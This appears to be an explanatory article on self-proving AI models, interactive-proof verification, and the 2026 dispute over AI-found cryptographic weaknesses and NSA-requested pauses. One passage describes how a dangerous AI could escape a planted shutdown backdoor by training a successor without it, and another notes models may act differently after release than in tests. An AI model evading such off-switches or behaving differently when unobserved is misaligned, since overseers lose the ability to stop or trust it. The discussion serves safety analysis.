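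When the inputs are all yes-or-no values, the buyer can sometimes repair the whole model instead of one answer at a time. Any rule on such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of "yes" values in some group of inputs is odd or even. The method works if every parity in the true rule has a fairly large weight. This "Fourier-heavy" class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The buyer questions the suspect model to find out which parities matter, which works because the answers of an accurate model reveal every important one. The buyer then calculates the weights from trusted data instead of using the model's own.

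The buyer can check that the suspect model is accurate on average by testing it on a few examples. But the buyer generally has to assume that the true rule belongs to the right class, and the guarantee fails if it doesn't. The main theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, which is unlikely to hold for houses or tax returns. For linear rules, the method saves only a modest amount of work, because fitting a new linear model is usually easy. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they don't apply to chatbots, whose correct replies don't follow such simple rules.

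### Where the guarantees stop

The biggest problem for self-proving models is that few real tasks have a precise definition of a correct answer. Computing a greatest common divisor has one, unlike writing a fair summary or giving good medical advice. Aaronson makes the same point about using interactive proofs for alignment. Theorems like Shamir's apply to mathematical statements, so one would first have to state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" mathematically, which he suggests is about 90% of the problem.

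A self-proving model needs a task where proofs are short enough for a model to write and quick enough to check. Even a precisely defined task may not meet this requirement. For example, the best move in a chess position has an exact definition, but nobody knows a practical way to prove that a move is best in most positions. At present, a self-proving model also needs separate training for each task.

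Some important tasks meet these conditions. Amit and colleagues count systems that write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, as self-proving models. The same approach can work for software when someone has specified exactly what the code should do. The researchers also extended their definition to approximate answers, so a verifier could accept an estimate that is close enough.

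Other researchers have tried to do without a handwritten verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the verifier is a model that learns to check the prover. This could cover many more tasks, but a learned verifier doesn't come with a proof of soundness, which was the main appeal of a handwritten one. A person could also act as the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research assumes the verifier checks correctly, which is a poor assumption when the verifier is a person.

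*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way for a model's owner to prove statistical claims about the model, such as averages, even when the owner and the verifier sometimes get different results on the same input. This would be useful for checking a company's claims about its own tests, but not for checking whether a particular answer is right.

In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some models and under cryptographic assumptions, no outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones if it uses much less computing power than the model.

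Aaronson, who has worked on alignment for several years, said that nearly all the field's progress has come from trying things out. He worries that methods supported only by experiments will fail against a superintelligence. But he still has no systematic account of what theorists can do about this, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might help.

One of these problems is how models behave on inputs unlike those in their training. Aaronson thinks this is close to the whole alignment problem, because a model that behaves well in tests may act differently after release, and theorists can prove very little about such cases. Soundness is a rare exception because it holds for unfamiliar questions too. A self-proving model might fail to prove its answers to them, but it still couldn't get a false answer past the verifier.

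In another of his examples, a developer deliberately plants a backdoor, a secret command that shuts down a dangerous AI. Even if the AI couldn't find the command, it might train a successor that lacks it. An undetectable backdoor may therefore still be removable, which helps the tax authority but is a problem for anyone relying on a backdoor as an off switch.

Goldwasser has responded to the problem of definitions by looking for better ones. In 2026 she co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that wants developers to design AI systems around safety guarantees specified in advance. Its founders point out that cryptographers have made vague ideas precise before. Goldwasser and Micali, for example, defined "secure encryption" in the 1980s. This is a real precedent, but keeping a message secret is a much narrower goal than making an AI system safe, and RESI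 has yet to show that the same approach will work.

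## What the directors have said about AI risk, and the 2026 dispute over encryption

Karp, the founding director, did not mention the dangers of AI when he described his plans for the institute to SIAM News in 2012, but that doesn't show what he thinks of them. Guruswami's views on AI risk are also unclear, and the workshops held while he was interim director are not enough to establish them.

Goldwasser has said more. In May 2018, less than five months into her term as director, she warned on the civics podcast Future Hindsight (2018) that apps collect more personal information than people realize. She also said that algorithms can repeat old unfairness because they learn from existing social norms, even though they seem fair because a machine runs them. She added that people who work out which algorithm is in use can poison its data to get the result they want. She proposed public pressure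 as part of the remedy, such as no longer supporting companies that mishandle private data.

Both the worry about poisoned data and her later research on backdoors assume that someone is trying to corrupt the system. In her interview for UCNI's 2023–24 report, published after she left the directorship, she said that cryptography had been crucial to "privacy and verification in the presence of adversaries" and that people should be able to get value from data without fully sharing it.

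She did not take a position in either interview on whether people could lose control of AI or whether it could cause human extinction. Her part in founding RESI suggests that she takes superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. In December 2026 she entered a dispute about a more immediate danger, that AI might break the encryption that protects the internet.

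### What the AI companies found

Public-key encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, for example, is secure only as long as splitting a very large number into its two prime factors is impractical. A powerful enough quantum computer could do that and also break elliptic-curve encryption, the other common method. Post-quantum cryptography means encryption and signature methods designed to withstand such computers. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard roughly means finding the grid point nearest to a given spot.

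In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither result affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattices, which included an attack on certain "structured" lattices that would need a quantum computer to run. An unstructured scheme needs a large table of unrelated numbers, while a structured one builds the table by shifting a few rows. This makes keys much smaller but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of cryptographers, found that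 the attack would take more computation than attacks already known against ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography in use today and reported them privately to the government. These findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, though many people confused the two. The companies' findings prompted the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, to issue a warning on December 2. The NSA (2026) described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat." The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat," according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

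Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that nobody has said which methods have the weaknesses, or whether the attacks break them completely. The official advice to switch to post-quantum methods suggests that the problem lies in RSA, elliptic curves or both, but this is a guess.

### Whether the companies paused their research

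The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier.

Accounts differ on whether the companies paused their work. Their joint statement of December 5 announced no pause. The next day, VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. In the latest and most specific report, a Reuters story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They said Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and one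 of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the same months for the pauses but dates the NSA's order to the week of the public warning, which is inconsistent with those months. A pause is therefore likely, but no company has confirmed one.

The Reuters sources also described rules the NSA is considering. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

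### Goldwasser's argument

Goldwasser, by then at MIT, replied on December 4, before the proposed rules became public, in the Fortune article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepted caution about publishing discoveries but opposed slowing the research.

She also has money at stake, as Fortune disclosed. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. Practical versions mostly use structured lattices, so her company benefits if customers trust those lattices. Her reassurance about lattices has some outside support, since the NSA has announced no plan to drop ML-KEM. Her financial stake is a better reason for caution about her broader claim that the world needs more cryptography.

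Her first premise is that the findings do not show that the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. Finding a weakness can be a major mathematical result even if attackers cannot use it. If the best attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps and someone finds one that takes 2¹²⁰, the new attack is 256 times faster, but a machine running a billion billion steps a second would still need about 42 billion years to complete it.

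The published lattice attack is of this kind. Goldwasser says it would take astronomical resources, doesn't improve attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods, and doesn't affect unstructured lattices. On the undisclosed findings, she relies on the government's assessment that there is no immediate and widespread threat. That part of her case is weaker because outsiders can't check it.

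She then argues that testing makes cryptography stronger. Nobody has proved that factoring or the lattice problems are hard, so the main reason to trust a method is that skilled people have tried to break it and failed. HAWK is a good example, since researchers found its weakness while it was still a candidate. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage posted by Willison (2026), called this an ideal time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world is already choosing new methods. He made an exception for the case where AI defeats all the hard problems at once. Blaze (2026), another cryptographer, wrote on November 30 that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

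This premise is less convincing for methods already in wide use. If someone finds a practical attack on RSA, knowing about it protects people only once they have replaced RSA. Until then, it helps anyone who wants to read their messages.

Goldwasser adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few AI labs. A rival with a good enough model and enough computing power could make the same discoveries independently. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. A delay of a few months could still help if people used the time to repair their systems.

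She wants AI labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers to coordinate disclosure, so that people have time to assess a dangerous result and fix what it affects. Anthropic did roughly this with the lattice papers, which it showed privately to several cryptographers before publishing. The undisclosed findings were harder to handle because officials had to urge people to upgrade without saying what was wrong, and rumors spread. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

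Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent, might make this easier, because a lab could use one to prove that it has an attack without revealing the attack. Some mathematicians have begun to hide results in this way. But Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept a quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse, and the secrecy backfired.

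Goldwasser thinks people should prepare for post-quantum methods now and choose key sizes that leave a margin for AI to improve attacks. Waiting is risky because, as the NSA warns, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and switching can't protect data they have already copied. Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years and needs five years to switch. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 25, so a practical attack at any time in the next 25 years would expose some of the hospital's records.

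The NSA wants operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption immediately, ahead of a January 1 deadline described in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). It also wants new equipment to have enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again. That is sensible, since the lattice papers concern the family of methods that everyone is moving to. Owners may have to replace devices that have signature checks built into their hardware.

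### The case for restricting the research

Working out a new attack also creates the risk that someone will steal it. US intelligence officials fear that China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. He reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If Goldwasser is right that discoveries won't stay in a few labs, that is also a reason to make fewer dangerous ones while the old encryption methods are still in use.

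Careful disclosure doesn't remove this risk, because a thief can act before anyone publishes. It is also hard to allow only defensive research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that making a new method resistant means looking for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older methods. He thinks the government is right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees the results. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the government should decide, but he sees large risks in every option.

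A pause helps only until someone else catches up. If Anthropic stopped in October 2026, different estimates of China's lag give very different dates for Chinese models to reach the same level:

| Estimated lag | Who gives it | Chinese models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Unnamed estimates in Geo News | About January 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months | Nic Carter, quoted by Mowshowitz | April to July 2027 |
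| About 12 months | Mowshowitz | About October 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. On the shortest estimate, the pause would stop being useful well before then. The two companies would finish a few months before the longest estimate runs out, but many other organizations probably would not finish in time.

The pause also has a downside that grows over time. The companies don't learn which methods are about to fail, and this makes it harder to persuade people to replace them. Meanwhile, general progress in AI keeps making code-breaking easier. Mowshowitz expects that things would break rather quickly if the labs resumed after a long pause. He thinks only slowing AI as a whole could delay this by much more than a year.

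Other critics object to the NSA's role. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan for encryption hardware whose keys the government would hold. Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. Leaks in 2013 revealed that the NSA had also secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys in order to weaken it. An agency with that history might use an attack before warning anyone about it. Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" in charge.

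Security clearances would cause a more practical problem, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers. One of the Reuters sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

A short pause seems defensible if the companies and the government use the time to replace vulnerable systems. Lasting restrictions are much harder to justify, because they would keep American researchers from finding weaknesses that others will probably find anyway.

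### The joint statement of December 5

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly took Goldwasser's side. In the statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, they said they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. They cited her article's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Both companies have an interest in continuing this research, but if the Reuters sources are right, they had stopped it by the time they wrote this. They could have complied with a request they disagreed with, and the sources described frustration among researchers at the pause.

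The companies have restricted access to their findings and are withholding their methods, which fits Goldwasser's idea of careful disclosure. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This fits less well with her argument, because she credits much of the strength of modern cryptography to open research and independent review. A safeguard that stops a criminal from attacking RSA will also stop a university cryptographer from testing it, unless the companies make exceptions for researchers, and they didn't mention any.
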